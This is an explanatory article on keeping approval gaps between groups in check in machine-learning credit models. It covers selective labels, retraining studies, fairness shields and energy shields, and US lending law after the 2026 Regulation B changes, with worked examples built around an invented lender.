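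The lender's accuracy figures looked good throughout. One common measure is AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random good payer above a random defaulter. On the data the lender collected, its model had an AUC of 0.795, slightly higher than the 0.779 of the lender that started with representative data. On all applicants, its model's AUC was 0.671, compared with 0.777 for the other lender's.

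A temporary decision can have the same effect. In another of the simulations, the lender tightened its approval standard only in the first period, and the model refused the whole group in every later period. A lender that becomes stricter during a recession should check afterwards which groups' approval rates have not recovered.

Chien and colleagues tested two remedies. When the simulated lender approved 1% of refused applicants at random, the group's approval rate rose to 14.6%. The invented lender refuses 415 people a week, so approving 1% of them would mean about four extra loans, at an expected loss of roughly $2,600. When the simulated lender told refused applicants what to change, such as how much more to save, the rate rose to 41.6%. With both remedies, it reached 53.0%. The advice works well partly because every simulated applicant follows it and reapplies. In a simulated population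 with different links between features and repayment, it raised the rate to only 19%.

Another approach is to fill in the missing outcomes with predictions. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, show how this distorts a comparison of the shares of women and men who would repay:

measured gap = true gap + (*r*ʷ*e*ʷ − *r*ᵐ*e*ᵐ)

Here *r* is a group's refusal rate and *e* is the average prediction error among the people refused. If the lender refuses 45% of women, underestimates the repayment rate of those refused by 10 points and predicts correctly for men, the measured gap is wrong by 4.5 points.

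Keeping the measured gap and the distortion each below 2.5 points guarantees that the true gap is at most 5. The lender can estimate the distortion by giving extra weight to approved applicants who resemble the refused ones, but only if it has approved some applicants like that. Leaving out the refused applicants doesn't help. Valdrighi and colleagues point out that the equal opportunity difference among approved applicants is always zero, since everyone in that sample received a loan.

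### What updates have done to group gaps

Few experiments measure gaps between groups before and after updating a model on drifting data. The most detailed use medical records, where outcomes are known for everyone, so they don't test the problem of selective labels.

Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, trained models on operations from 2013 at US veterans' hospitals to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days. They followed the models through about 1.57 million later operations, up to 2023. In one version, software recalibrated a model's predictions, without rebuilding the model, whenever the predicted risks drifted away from the actual rates.

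The accuracy gap between women and men grew in all three original models. Updates returned the gap almost to its starting level for readmission, slowed its growth for death and made no clear difference for pneumonia. The pneumonia model also developed an accuracy gap between Black and White patients. Updates improved accuracy for both groups but did not close that gap. The software assessed drift and updates on the whole population, which was 91% men, so women's results had little influence.

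In *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026) compared several choices of training data for models that predicted weeks of severe high blood sugar in 496 young people with type 1 diabetes. They divided each of four datasets into six periods and retrained the models after each period. The table gives the average gap between groups in the share of weeks flagged as high risk, in percentage points.

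| Groups compared | No retraining | Latest period only | Random sample of past data | All past data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 22 | 16 | 18 | 18 |
| Age | 15 | 18 | 13 | 12 |
| Caregiver's education | 28 | 20 | 17 | 18 |
| Household income | 19 | 18 | 17 | 18 |

Retraining on all past data narrowed every gap, though the income gap narrowed by only a point. For sex, training on the latest period alone gave the smallest gap of the four, and the gap was wider than with no retraining only for age. The table therefore doesn't support Bilionis and colleagues' conclusion that this consistently widened the gaps. Each dataset had 99 to 181 patients, or about 16 to 30 per period, so differences of a few points could be chance.

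Retraining on all past data also has risks. In *When the Past Misleads*, Yao, Tang and colleagues (2025) studied predictions of which students would stay enrolled, using 12 years of records from 23 US community colleges. Adding older records could make predictions worse when the link between students' characteristics and their outcomes had changed. Differences in accuracy between groups could also grow when marginalised students' data had changed differently from their peers'. A lender could train candidate models on one, three and five years of data and compare their results for each group.

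### Adding a fairness limit to training

A training program can minimise prediction errors on the condition that the approval gap stays below 5 points. This narrows the gap on the training data whatever its cause, but it may not fully close a gap in real outcomes. *Fairness under Prediction Error in Predict-then-Optimize Pipelines* (2026) reports a test on US income data in which a constraint seemed to remove all the disparity in predicted outcomes but left about a third of the disparity in true outcomes. According to its analysis, more data would not remove the rest. The lender can count approvals directly, so this problem matters mainly for limits that depend on predicted repayment.

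A limit that works exactly as intended can still hurt the group it favours. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, analysed this with two formulas. If an applicant repays with probability ρ, the lender's expected profit *u* and the expected change Δ in the applicant's credit score are

*u* = *u*₊ρ + *u*₋(1 − ρ)

Δ = *c*₊ρ + *c*₋(1 − ρ)

where the plus sign marks the result of repayment and the minus sign the result of default. Adding up Δ for everyone approved and dividing by the size of the group gives the change in the group's average score.

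Suppose a lender makes $6,000 loans at 18% interest. After its cost of funds, it gains $780 on each loan that a borrower repays and loses $3,900 on each default. Repayment raises a borrower's score by 50 points, and default lowers it by 100. The applicants are as follows.

| Chance of repaying | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30 people | 540 people |
| 40% | 70 people | 360 people |

Without a fairness limit, the lender approves everyone in the first row and nobody in the second, so it approves 30% of group A and 60% of group B. Group A's average score rises by 10.5 points.

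If approval rates must be equal, the lender could refuse 270 good applicants from group B, giving up $84,240 in expected profit. It is cheaper to approve 30 riskier applicants from group A, at an expected loss of $60,840. About 18 of those 30 will default, and group A's average score falls by 1.5 points. With a 5-point tolerance, the lender approves 25 of them and group A's average score rises by 0.5 points, still far less than it would with no limit.

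In this example, the cheapest way to meet equal opportunity exactly is to refuse almost 200 good applicants from group B, which leaves group A's scores the same as they would be with no limit. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that equal approval rates can lower a group's average score in cases where equal opportunity does not.

The harm also affects later models. The 18 extra defaults go into credit records, where they count against applicants like those in group A when the model is next retrained. *FairSense* (2025) describes a simulated lending system in which this kind of feedback widens the gap between two groups until their approval rates violate the fairness requirement.

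But the result depends on the scores being right. If the 30 extra applicants really had a 70% chance of repaying, group A's average would rise by 12 points, more than it would without the limit. Liu and colleagues find that a fairness limit is less likely to do harm when a lender underestimates the group. They also assume that a refusal doesn't affect a person's score, which leaves out the harm of never getting to build a credit history.

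### Comparing the new model with the current one

Before a release, the current and retrained models should score the same recent applicants, excluding anyone in either model's training data. The comparison should cover the approval gap as well as overall accuracy. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) gives the example of a credit model that passes a fairness audit at launch and then, after retraining, keeps its accuracy while its approval gap widens past the limit.

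Comparing the gaps of two models is also biased. Ceross and Zhu (2026) explain in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* that chance makes small gaps look bigger, because a gap counts as positive whichever group is ahead. Suppose the current model has no gap in its error rates and the new one has a gap of 5 points. With 500 people in one group and 2,000 in the other, the current model will show a gap of about 2 points on average, so the increase will look like 3 points instead of 5. Averaging over more months does not remove this bias.

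The statistical method also affects the conclusion. In 2,000 simulated audits, Ceross and Zhu used two standard methods on the same data to calculate the 95% interval for the change in the gap. The second method produced more correct conclusions than the first (376 versus 78), but also more wrong ones (43 versus 3). In 13 audits, it indicated a reduction in the gap that had not happened. The lender should therefore choose the method, and the smallest change it cares about, before anyone sees the results.

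Even when the gap really does shrink, the error rate for one group can get worse. In US Census data on employment, regular updates narrowed the gap in false positive rates between Black and White people by 0.7 points when every record counted equally, but widened it by 0.5 points when population weights were applied. The rate for Black people got worse in both cases. The committee therefore needs to see each group's rates as well as the gap.

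Once the committee approves, the lender can send a tenth of applications to the new model for the first week. With about 50 people in each group, the standard error of the gap is almost 10 percentage points, so the trial is too small to test fairness. The lender can still use it to find more obvious faults, such as a rate in the wrong units.

### Rolling back, referring cases and adjusting scores

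Rolling back to the previous model takes minutes and works well if the gap appeared with a new release. It doesn't help if the applicants have changed, because that affects the old model too. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, a 2022 paper on medicine, lists questions that researchers and policymakers still have to settle, including whether and when a change in fairness justifies pausing a model.

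Reviewing 415 refusals a week, at 20 minutes each, would take three or four loan officers working full time. The lender could refer only the cases most unfamiliar to its model, but this affects groups unequally. When Bilionis and colleagues had their model withhold predictions for unfamiliar cases, 8.4% of lower-income patients had predictions withheld for more than a tenth of their weeks, compared with 5.3% of higher-income patients. In one dataset, withholding predictions narrowed the demographic parity gap between age groups but widened the equal opportunity gap.

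The lender can also keep the model and change the cut-off score for approval. *Improving Fairness in Credit Lending Models using Subgroup Threshold Optimization* (Ying and Thomas, 2024) proposed a separate cut-off for each group. Ying and Haokun Du have since applied the idea to people with thin credit files, such as students and recent immigrants, whose short financial histories give a model little data. *Making AI Credit Decisions Fairer Without Sacrificing Performance* (Ying, 2026) describes their work, which used 1.53 million loan applications and four common types of model. The models' predictions were up to 20% worse for people with thin files, depending on the model and the measure.

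| Aim of the cut-offs | Reduction in the performance gap |
|---|---|
| Smallest gap between groups | nearly 100% |
| Balance of fairness and performance | about 49% |
| Best predictions | about 31% |

The cut-offs with the smallest gap also earned the highest profit, although they lowered predictive performance for some groups. According to Ying, this is because they admitted good borrowers whom the models had refused for lack of data. The gaps are in predictive performance between groups defined by their credit files, so the result does not show that separate cut-offs for women and men would profitably narrow an approval gap.

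In a less encouraging 2022 working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, Meursault and colleagues found that separate cut-offs for poorer and richer neighbourhoods reduced the gap between them, but classed more future defaulters as good risks. More sophisticated models made the trade-off less severe. The two findings are compatible because a lower cut-off makes money when the scores understate a group's ability to repay and loses money when they are accurate. A lender can find out which is true by lending to a small random sample of the people just below the cut-off.

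Estimates of the loss of accuracy depend on how researchers count errors. In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025), adjusting cut-offs by group reduced accuracy by 13.3 points in the worst-served subgroup, but by only 3.2 points when both outcomes carried equal weight. *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) reports that a related method, recalibrating the scores for each group, cut the average approval gap by 2.6 points over several test years, including a simulated recession, with no loss of AUC.

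A new cut-off takes effect at once and needs no new training data, so it is a practical fallback while the lender retrains the model. However, it requires the lender to use each applicant's group in the decision, and Liu and colleagues note that this may face legal challenges. A cut-off that balances approvals for March's applicants also may not balance them for September's, so the lender has to monitor it as closely as the model.

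## Overriding decisions to keep the gap within its limit

A separate cut-off for each group narrows the approval gap on average, but the gap in any one batch of applications can still exceed the 5-point limit by chance. A fairness shield is a program that overrides some of the model's decisions to keep the gap within the limit in every batch. Cano, Henzinger and colleagues (2024) introduced the idea in *Fairness Shields*.

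For each application, the shield receives the applicant's group, the model's recommendation and the cost of overriding it, then makes the final decision. It doesn't need access to the model or to the applicant's income and debts, so a lender could use one with a model it rents.

The cost assigned to each change determines which decisions the shield changes first. Cano and colleagues suggest basing it on the model's confidence, so that the shield changes borderline decisions first. The invented lender could use dollars instead. On its figures, refusing a $6,000 loan at 18% to someone with a 10% chance of default gives up $312 of expected profit, while approving someone with a 30% chance loses $624. A shield that minimised lost dollars would therefore often refuse good applicants from the group that is ahead. The credit committee could assign a higher cost to refusals to discourage this.

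### Finding the cheapest overrides

Suppose the shield handles batches of *T* applications and the limit on the gap is κ. The shield must minimise the expected total cost of its overrides while keeping the gap at or below κ after *T* decisions, for every possible sequence of applicants and recommendations. The gap may exceed κ before the end of the batch.

The solution works backwards from the end. Let *V*(*h*) be the lowest expected cost still to come after a history *h* of applicants and decisions. At the end of the batch, *V* is zero if the gap is within the limit and infinite if it is not. Before the end,

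*V*(*h*) = Σ *P*(*x*) × min{ *V*(*h*, keep), *c* + *V*(*h*, override) }

The sum runs over every possible next case *x*, which consists of a group, a recommendation and an override cost *c*. For each case, the shield either keeps the recommendation or reverses it at cost *c*, whichever has the lower cost. The infinite cost rules out any choice that could leave the shield unable to meet the limit.

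A batch of three applicants is small enough to solve by hand. Suppose each applicant is equally likely to be a woman or a man, and the model is equally likely to recommend approval or refusal. Half the cases are borderline, with a penalty of 0.2 for overriding the model, and half are clear, with a penalty of 1, so the average penalty is 0.6. The limit on the gap is 50 points, because the gap can take only a few values with three people. If only one group applies, the gap counts as zero.

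The gap then exceeds its limit only when two people from one group get the same decision and the third person, from the other group, gets the opposite one. The table gives the expected cost of the last decision.

| First two applicants | When the shield must override the third recommendation | Probability | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same group, different decisions | Never | 0 | 0 |
| Different groups, same decision | Never | 0 | 0 |
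| Same group, same decision | It would give the other group the opposite decision | 1/4 | 0.15 |
| Different groups, different decisions | It would repeat the decision that group already got | 1/2 | 0.30 |

One step earlier, the lender has approved a man, and the model recommends refusing a woman. Keeping the refusal has an expected future cost of 0.30. Approving her has an immediate cost of 0.2 if she is a borderline case or 1 if she is a clear refusal, with no further cost. The shield therefore approves her if she is a borderline case and lets a clear refusal stand, at an average cost of 0.25. If the second applicant is instead a man whom the model approves, the shield keeps the approval, at a cost of 0.15. The other two cases have no cost. The average over the four cases is (0.25 + 0.15 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.10, and by symmetry it is the same whatever the first decision was.

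Without a shield, 19% of these batches would break the limit. A shield that overrode only the last applicant's decision would also meet the limit, but at an average cost of 0.1125.

Each applicant can add any of eight combinations of group, recommendation and final decision, so the number of possible histories grows exponentially, reaching about 10⁹⁰ for a batch of 100. But the final gap depends only on four counts, the numbers of applicants and approvals in each group, and histories with the same counts have the same future cost. A batch of 100 has only 4.6 million combinations of counts, and that number grows with roughly the fourth power of the batch size. Cano and colleagues calculated a shield for a batch of this size in about a second, using 30 MB of memory. The lender's weekly 1,000 applications would have 42 billion combinations, which at the same rate would take about two and a half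 hours and 270 GB.

Once the table exists, each live decision is a quick lookup. If several servers handle applications, they have to share one set of counts, or two of them could each issue the last refusal the limit allows.

The shield needs an estimate of *P*(*x*). A bad estimate makes the overrides less efficient, but the limit is still guaranteed to hold as long as the estimate assigns every possible case a nonzero probability.

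### What the shields did to accuracy

Cano and colleagues tested shields on four public data sets covering income, reoffending, credit risk and bank marketing. They trained one standard model and four fairness-adjusted models for each task, and set limits of 5, 10, 15 and 20 points. Batches had 100 decisions for demographic parity and 75 for equal opportunity. The models never broke the limit with a shield, but without one they broke it in 44% of cases for demographic parity and 65% for equal opportunity.

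The 44% does not mean that the models were biased that often. With about 50 people in each group and a true approval rate of 60% in both, the gap would exceed a 5-point limit by chance in about six batches out of ten. Much of what a shield corrects in short batches is therefore chance variation. For an even-handed lender, someone with perfect hindsight would need to change about two decisions in each batch of 100, or some 20 a week. If the limit applied to the week as a whole, fewer than one change a week would be enough.

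*Towards Responsible AI*, Cano's thesis, explains that the reported losses of accuracy are relative to the original accuracy, so a 54% loss from an accuracy of 76% leaves about 34%, not 22%. For equal opportunity with a 10-point limit, the losses range from 2% to 60%, and on the German Credit data they all exceed 50%. The table converts the losses for the standard models into approximate accuracies, and the last column shows what a program would score by answering "no" to everyone.

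| Data set and groups | No shield | Demographic parity shield | Equal opportunity shield | "No" to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income, sex | 85% | 84% | 75% | 75% |
| Bank Marketing, age | 91% | 83% | 89% | 89% |
| COMPAS reoffending, race | 65% | 64% | 53% | 54% |
| German Credit, sex | 76% | 75% | 34% | 30% |

The last two columns are so close that the equal opportunity shields probably refused nearly everyone. This satisfies the limit because two groups with no approvals have no gap. It probably happened because this shield receives the correct answer only after each decision but must meet the limit whatever those answers are. Approving everyone would also have met the limit, with an accuracy of 70% on German Credit. But the shields' cost estimates were based on models that recommended approval and refusal equally often, so approval had little advantage over refusal in those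 estimates. Loosening the limit to 20 points still left a loss of about 25% when the groups were men and women in German Credit. A real lender could not run this shield, because the lender would have no repayment outcomes for refused applicants.

The demographic parity shields did much better. With a 10-point limit, they reduced accuracy by less than 4% on every data set except Bank Marketing, where the smaller age group makes up only 2.6% of the data. A batch of 100 contains two or three members of that group. With three, the group's approval rate can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, and the shield has to bring the other group's rate within 10 points of one of those values.

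### Fair periods that add up to an unfair whole

A lender makes decisions indefinitely, so it might simply start a new shield for each batch. This can fail badly.

| | Group A approved | Group B approved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period one | 0 of 1 | 0 of 9 | 0 points |
| Period two | 9 of 9 | 1 of 1 | 0 points |
| Both together | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 80 points |

The lender treated the groups identically within each period, but most of group B applied when the lender was refusing everyone. With longer periods, the combined gap in this kind of example can get arbitrarily close to 100 points.

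Cano and colleagues propose three ways to handle repeated periods. The first reuses the same shield every time. It guarantees the combined limit only if each group sends the same number of applicants in every period.

The second method also reuses one shield, but keeps both groups' approval rates inside a fixed band, such as 55% to 60%. Merging periods averages each group's rates, so the combined rates also stay in the band. For a 5-point band, the guarantee requires at least 20 applicants from each group in every period, because a smaller group may have no possible rate inside the band. If a group makes up 10% of applicants, a period with 100 applicants will include at least 20 of its members only about once in 500 periods.

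The third, the dynamic shield, calculates a new shield at the start of each period from the whole record so far. Each group must have enough applicants that one more decision cannot move the gap too far. Suppose the lender has seen only two women, approving one, and has approved half of the men. If the next 99 applicants are men, the men's approval rate must stay within 5 points of 50% in case the last applicant is a man too. But if the last applicant is a woman, the women's rate will become 33% or 67%, and neither decision will meet the limit.

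When their conditions fail, the second and third shields stop intervening until the next period. The lender should log each time this happens.

The dynamic shield did best in simulations of ten periods of 50 decisions with the standard models. The accuracy losses in the table are for demographic parity with a 10-point limit.

| Shield | Demographic parity limit met | Equal opportunity limit met | Accuracy lost |
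|---|---|---|---|
| Same shield reused | 95.7% | 100% | 2.0–8.5% |
| Fixed band | 83.1% | 56.4% | 6.0–11.9% |
| Dynamic | 100% | 100% | 0.5–2.1% |

The reused shield's condition never held in these runs, so its good results were not guaranteed. The dynamic shield's condition always held for demographic parity and held about half the time for equal opportunity.

Most of the dynamic shield's accuracy loss came in the early periods. As the record grows, each new decision moves the total gap less, so the shield has less to correct. That is also a weakness for a lender. After 40 weeks with an approval rate of 60% for both sexes, the lender could approve every man and refuse every woman for two weeks, and the gap over the whole record would still be only 4.8 points. The lender would still need its four-week monitor to catch this.

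### Energy shields

These shields either leave a decision alone or override it with certainty. *Energy Shields for Fairness* describes a gentler kind, which overrides at random and does so more often as the gap grows. A decision that would narrow the current gap *M* always stands. The shield reverses a decision that would widen it with probability ζ(*M*). One of the functions in the paper, adapted here to aim for a gap of zero, is

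ζ(*M*) = 1 − *e*^(−128*M*²)

The probability is 5% when the gap is 2 points, 27% at 5 points and 72% at 10.

Suppose the lender's model approves 62% of men and 55% of women. The shield changes these rates to 0.62(1 − ζ) for men and 0.55 + 0.45ζ for women, so the new gap is 0.07 − 1.07ζ. The gap settles where this equals *M*, at about 1.9 percentage points, with ζ at 4.7%. In a typical week of 1,000 applications, the shield would refuse about 15 men the model had approved and approve about 11 women it had refused.

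The paper proves that the gap converges to such a point with probability 1 if the model's approval rates stay fixed. The earlier shields have no comparable long-run guarantee. In exchange, the gap stays within the limit in the short run only with high probability, and the proven bound is weak for a lender of this size. Even if the model had no gap of its own, the lender would need about 94,000 decisions, or almost two years, before the bound on the chance of exceeding 5 points fell to 5%. The proof also assumes that the model's own gap is within the tolerated range, so it would not cover a model with a 7-point gap. The paper acknowledges that its bounds are loose over short periods, and uses exact calculation for those periods when choosing the function.

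The paper compares the energy shield with two of the earlier shields on 18 combinations of data, groups and training methods, with 500 decisions per run.

| Shield | Gap after a third of the run | Gap at the end | Overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 4.3 points | 2.6 points | 24.7 |
| Same shield reused | 4.5 points | 3.6 points | 23.5 |
| Dynamic | 7.2 points | 7.2 points | 5.9 |

All three had a 15-point limit, but the energy shield also had a long-run target of 7.5 points, which explains part of its lead. The dynamic shield kept the average gap well within 15 points with a quarter of the overrides, so a lender that only needs to stay within a limit can use it and override fewer decisions. The energy shield missed its long-run target in one combination, ending with an average gap of 9.5 points after fewer than one override per run. The comparison does not include accuracy.

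### Does it matter who applied before you?

Suppose a man applies third in the three-person batch, after the lender has approved another man and refused a woman. The model recommends approval, but the shield changes the decision to a refusal. If he had applied first, the lender would have approved the same application. His finances don't explain the refusal, and he can't do anything to change it.

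*Towards Responsible AI* gives an example from hiring. A company in a bilingual country screens 50 candidates with a 20-point limit on the gap in acceptance rates between speakers of the two languages. After 48, it has accepted 12 of 24 speakers of language A and 17 of 24 speakers of language B. The 49th candidate speaks B and is excellent, so the shield accepts her. To stay within the limit, the company must then accept the last candidate if they speak A and reject them if they speak B, however good or bad they are.

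Override costs give strong applicants some protection because the shield changes borderline cases first when it can. Near the end of a batch, it may have no choice about which decisions to change. The experiments in *Fairness Shields* gave every override the same cost, so they do not measure how much protection strong applicants would get.

A defender of shields can also question whether the two applicants are alike. If the model underestimates women, a woman with the same score as a man is the better risk, and approving her corrects an error. This is a good reply when a biased model causes the gap. It doesn't justify refusing people because of a gap that arose by chance, as the shield will do to many people in short batches.

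Energy shields reduce the role of timing. Once the gap has settled, every man whom the model approves has about a 4.7% chance of refusal, no matter when he applies. But two men with identical applications can still get different answers, and the lender would have to tell one of them that he was refused at random. *Towards Responsible AI* suggests giving the shield's decision to a human expert as advice instead. A loan officer could then approve a strong applicant whom the shield would refuse, but the shield would no longer guarantee that the gap stays within its limit.

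To guarantee that the gap stays within its limit, a lender must either give everyone in a group the same answer or let earlier decisions affect later ones. If a rule judges each application separately, and approves some men and refuses some women, a batch could by chance consist entirely of men it approves and women it refuses. The gap would then be 100 percentage points.

Whether this is acceptable depends on the purpose of the limit. The bilingual company needs a team that can serve speakers of both languages, so the last place can reasonably depend on who already has a job there. A borrower has no such interest in the sex of the previous borrower. If the lender worries that its model underrates women, separate cut-offs address that directly, and two men with the same score get the same answer regardless of the order in which they apply. The lender then has to accept that chance will push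 the gap over 5 points in some weeks.

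## What the law allows lenders to do with age and group membership

If a fairness shield rejects a man because the lender has already approved too many men, it treats him worse because of his sex, a protected attribute. Lawyers call this disparate treatment. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral rule has unequal effects, for example if a lender requires every applicant to earn $30,000 a year and so turns away more women than men. Where the law recognises disparate impact, that rule is unlawful if the lender has no good business reason for it or could have met the same need in a less harmful way.

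In the United States, the main law is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 (ECOA), which covers every kind of credit. It bans discrimination by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, among other grounds. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes the detailed rules, known as Regulation B, and changed several of them in 2026.

### A lower price for under-25s

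Under the lender's rate cap, a 22-year-old pays 18% while a 30-year-old with the same risk pays 21.4%. The Federal Reserve's version of Regulation B (eCFR) defines discrimination as treating an applicant "less favorably than other applicants", which gives the 30-year-old a good claim.

ECOA's special rules on age don't make the cap legal. A credit-scoring system may use age to predict risk if the lender can show that the system is statistically sound and doesn't count old age against anyone aged 62 or over. Age is the only protected attribute that such a system may use, according to the CFPB's final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026). But the cap doesn't predict risk, and it gives the largest discounts to the young borrowers with the highest predicted risk.

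The CFPB's official commentary also allows better terms for applicants aged 62 or over. A discount that starts at a younger age is lawful only within a special purpose credit programme, which reserves credit for people with a particular social need. BankersOnline's question-and-answer page *Seniors DDA Violates Reg B* describes a bank that wanted to offer its seniors' account from age 55. The bank had to remove any discount on loan interest from the account.

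Until July 2026, the lender might have fitted its cap into such a programme, because a for-profit lender could serve a group that would otherwise probably be refused credit or get it on worse terms. The new rule drops the option of worse terms, so the group must consist of people who would not get the credit at all. The lender also needs evidence that each participant would have gone without it because of their age. The 22-year-old already qualifies for a loan at 21.4%. The lender could argue that the credit in question is a loan at 18%, which it would not otherwise make, but that argument is weak now that worse terms no longer count.

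Capping every loan at 18% would avoid the problem, but the lender would lose riskier borrowers of all ages. The lender could also cap the rate on a customer's first loan. Most of those customers would be young, but the cap would not use age. The lender's motive would matter, because the CFPB's rule still forbids neutral criteria that serve as proxies "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals based on protected characteristics". If the credit committee chose first loans because new borrowers often misjudge costs, the lender has a reason unrelated to age. But if the committee's minutes or a programmer's note in the version history describe the cap as a way to keep the under-25 discount, they are evidence against the lender.

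### Neutral rules after the 2026 change

From 1977, Regulation B referred to an "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a neutral practice with unequal results. The CFPB's rule removed it effective 21 July 2026.

| Subject | Before 21 July 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral practices with unequal effects | Regulation B recognised an effects test | Regulation B denies that ECOA contains one, but still bans intentional proxies |
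| People a for-profit special programme may serve | Those who would probably be refused, or offered worse terms | Only those who would not get the credit |
| Attributes the programme may select by | Any, if the programme met the conditions | Not race, colour, national origin or sex |
| Proof required | A written plan naming the group and the lending standards | Also evidence of need and, if the programme selects by a protected attribute, evidence for each participant |

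Few special programmes are likely to survive. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, by the consumer-law organisation NCLC, concludes that the rule practically ends those run by for-profit lenders. *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), by the law firm Venable, also predicts that lenders will be less likely to adopt them. In June the CFPB withdrew its guidance on how to run one, as PYMNTS's *CFPB Revokes Lending Guidance for Disadvantaged Borrowers* (2026) reported.

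The Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA itself covers disparate impact. The CFPB argues that the Act lacks the language about effects that the Court relied on in interpreting other discrimination laws. But a 1976 Senate report explicitly stated that courts were free to look at the effects of a lender's practices, and Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) add in *The Fair Lending Model* that courts have consistently read the Act to cover disparate impact. Today's Supreme Court gives much more weight to a statute's wording than to reports about it, but since 2024 judges have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* therefore considers it unclear whether the courts will agree with the CFPB.

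In October 2026, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups asked a federal court to overturn the changes (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). It was the second such lawsuit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. Applicants have five years to sue under ECOA, so courts could still be judging this December's loan decisions in the 2030s. But the Act protects a lender that followed an official regulation in good faith, even if a court later strikes the regulation down.

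That protection doesn't extend to other laws. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 covers home loans, including loans for repairs, so it would apply if the 22-year-old borrowed $6,000 to mend a roof. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that the Act covers disparate impact. HUD (2026), the federal housing department, has proposed a new rule on its disparate-impact regulations, but no regulation can overturn the Court's decision. Under that decision, a statistical gap like those a gap monitor reports is not enough, and the person suing must identify the policy that causes it. Age is not a protected attribute under the Act, so the rate cap raises no age claim under it.

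State law can go further than federal law. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender, over claims that its automated underwriting disadvantaged Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants. In September 2026, attorneys general from fourteen states issued guidance affirming that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections, including in lending (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). A lender in several states may therefore have to keep testing for unequal effects in all of them, since it would be awkward to run one model for New Jersey and another for its neighbours.

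### A monitored gap that triggers retraining

Neither federal lending law sets a maximum gap in approval rates. Lenders often borrow the four-fifths ratio, which has no legal force in lending. A California advisory panel devised it in the early 1970s. In 1978, four federal agencies adopted it in their hiring guidelines as a rule of thumb for deciding which employers to look at more closely. The EEOC has since voted to rescind those guidelines.

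A lender can also pass the test and still face a claim. In the week when approval rates were 55% for women and 62% for men, the ratio was well above four-fifths. But with 500 applicants in each group, chance alone would produce a gap of 7 points or more only about one time in 40, and a lawyer for the refused women could cite that figure in court. The lender would then have to explain the gap, perhaps by showing that the women who applied had lower incomes or more debt.

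The gap monitor needs each applicant's sex, but Regulation B generally forbids lenders from asking for it. Home lending is an exception, where the law requires lenders to ask. Another exception lets a lender collect the information to test its own compliance, provided it tells applicants that they need not answer. The lender can't use the answers to decide applications. Age is easier to obtain, because lenders already ask for a date of birth.

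Monitoring doesn't affect anyone's loan, so it carries little risk of disparate treatment. The risk in retraining depends on the method. Removing an input that widens the gap, or correcting faulty records, leaves a model that applies the same rule to women and men. Training with a fairness limit also produces a model that doesn't need an applicant's sex as an input, but the training program uses sex to choose that model. Lawyers disagree about whether that use is lawful.

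The closest Supreme Court case is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), an employment case. New Haven discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam because White candidates had done much better than Black candidates. The Court held that this was disparate treatment, since the city had no strong evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. But the Court also accepted that an employer may consider fairness to every group while designing a test. If courts applied the same reasoning to lending, retraining a model for future applicants would be easier to defend than reversing decisions because of the applicants' sex.

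The CFPB's rule has made that defence harder, because a lender that retrains to avoid liability for unequal effects can no longer cite Regulation B as the source of that liability. It could cite state law, but that is in dispute too. The Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike down New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule, arguing that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices, which federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). The argument is weaker against repairs that never use race, such as dropping an unnecessary input, because the lender makes no race-conscious decision about any applicant.

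### An override that looks at group membership

A shield has the weakest legal position of the three designs. When it turns a man's approval into a refusal, it does so because of his sex, and a general aim of balance is no defence under ECOA. An energy shield has the same problem, since it never refuses an approved woman while women are behind. A special purpose programme can't justify these refusals, because a for-profit lender may no longer use one to select by sex. Even the old programmes only let a lender reserve credit for a group, not refuse ordinary loans to everyone else.

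Separate cut-offs for women and men fail for the same reason. The law is less clear about cut-offs that vary by neighbourhood. Meursault, Moulton and colleagues (2022), in *One Threshold Doesn’t Fit All*, tested such cut-offs at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia with US credit records from 2000 to 2021. They trained models to predict whether a person would fall at least 90 days behind on any account within two years. They then compared people in poorer areas, where the median income was below 80% of that in the surrounding metropolitan area, with everyone else.

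With a single cut-off for everyone, people who would not default were about 6 percentage points less likely to be classed as good risks if they lived in poorer areas. This gap, called an equal opportunity difference, arose because the scores predicted less accurately in those areas. A lower cut-off there greatly reduced the gap but also classed more future defaulters as good risks. The cut-offs work with any score, so a lender could apply them in the serving layer to a model it rents.

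Meursault and colleagues say it is unclear whether federal law would permit this. Neighbourhood income is not a protected attribute, but lenders usually avoid using location because it can stand in for race. Under the 2026 text, much would depend on why the lender chose the areas. A lender that lowered the cut-off because its scores were less accurate there could show the error rates, but a lender that chose the areas for their racial make-up would be using the kind of proxy that Regulation B still bans.

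### What lenders test and change in practice

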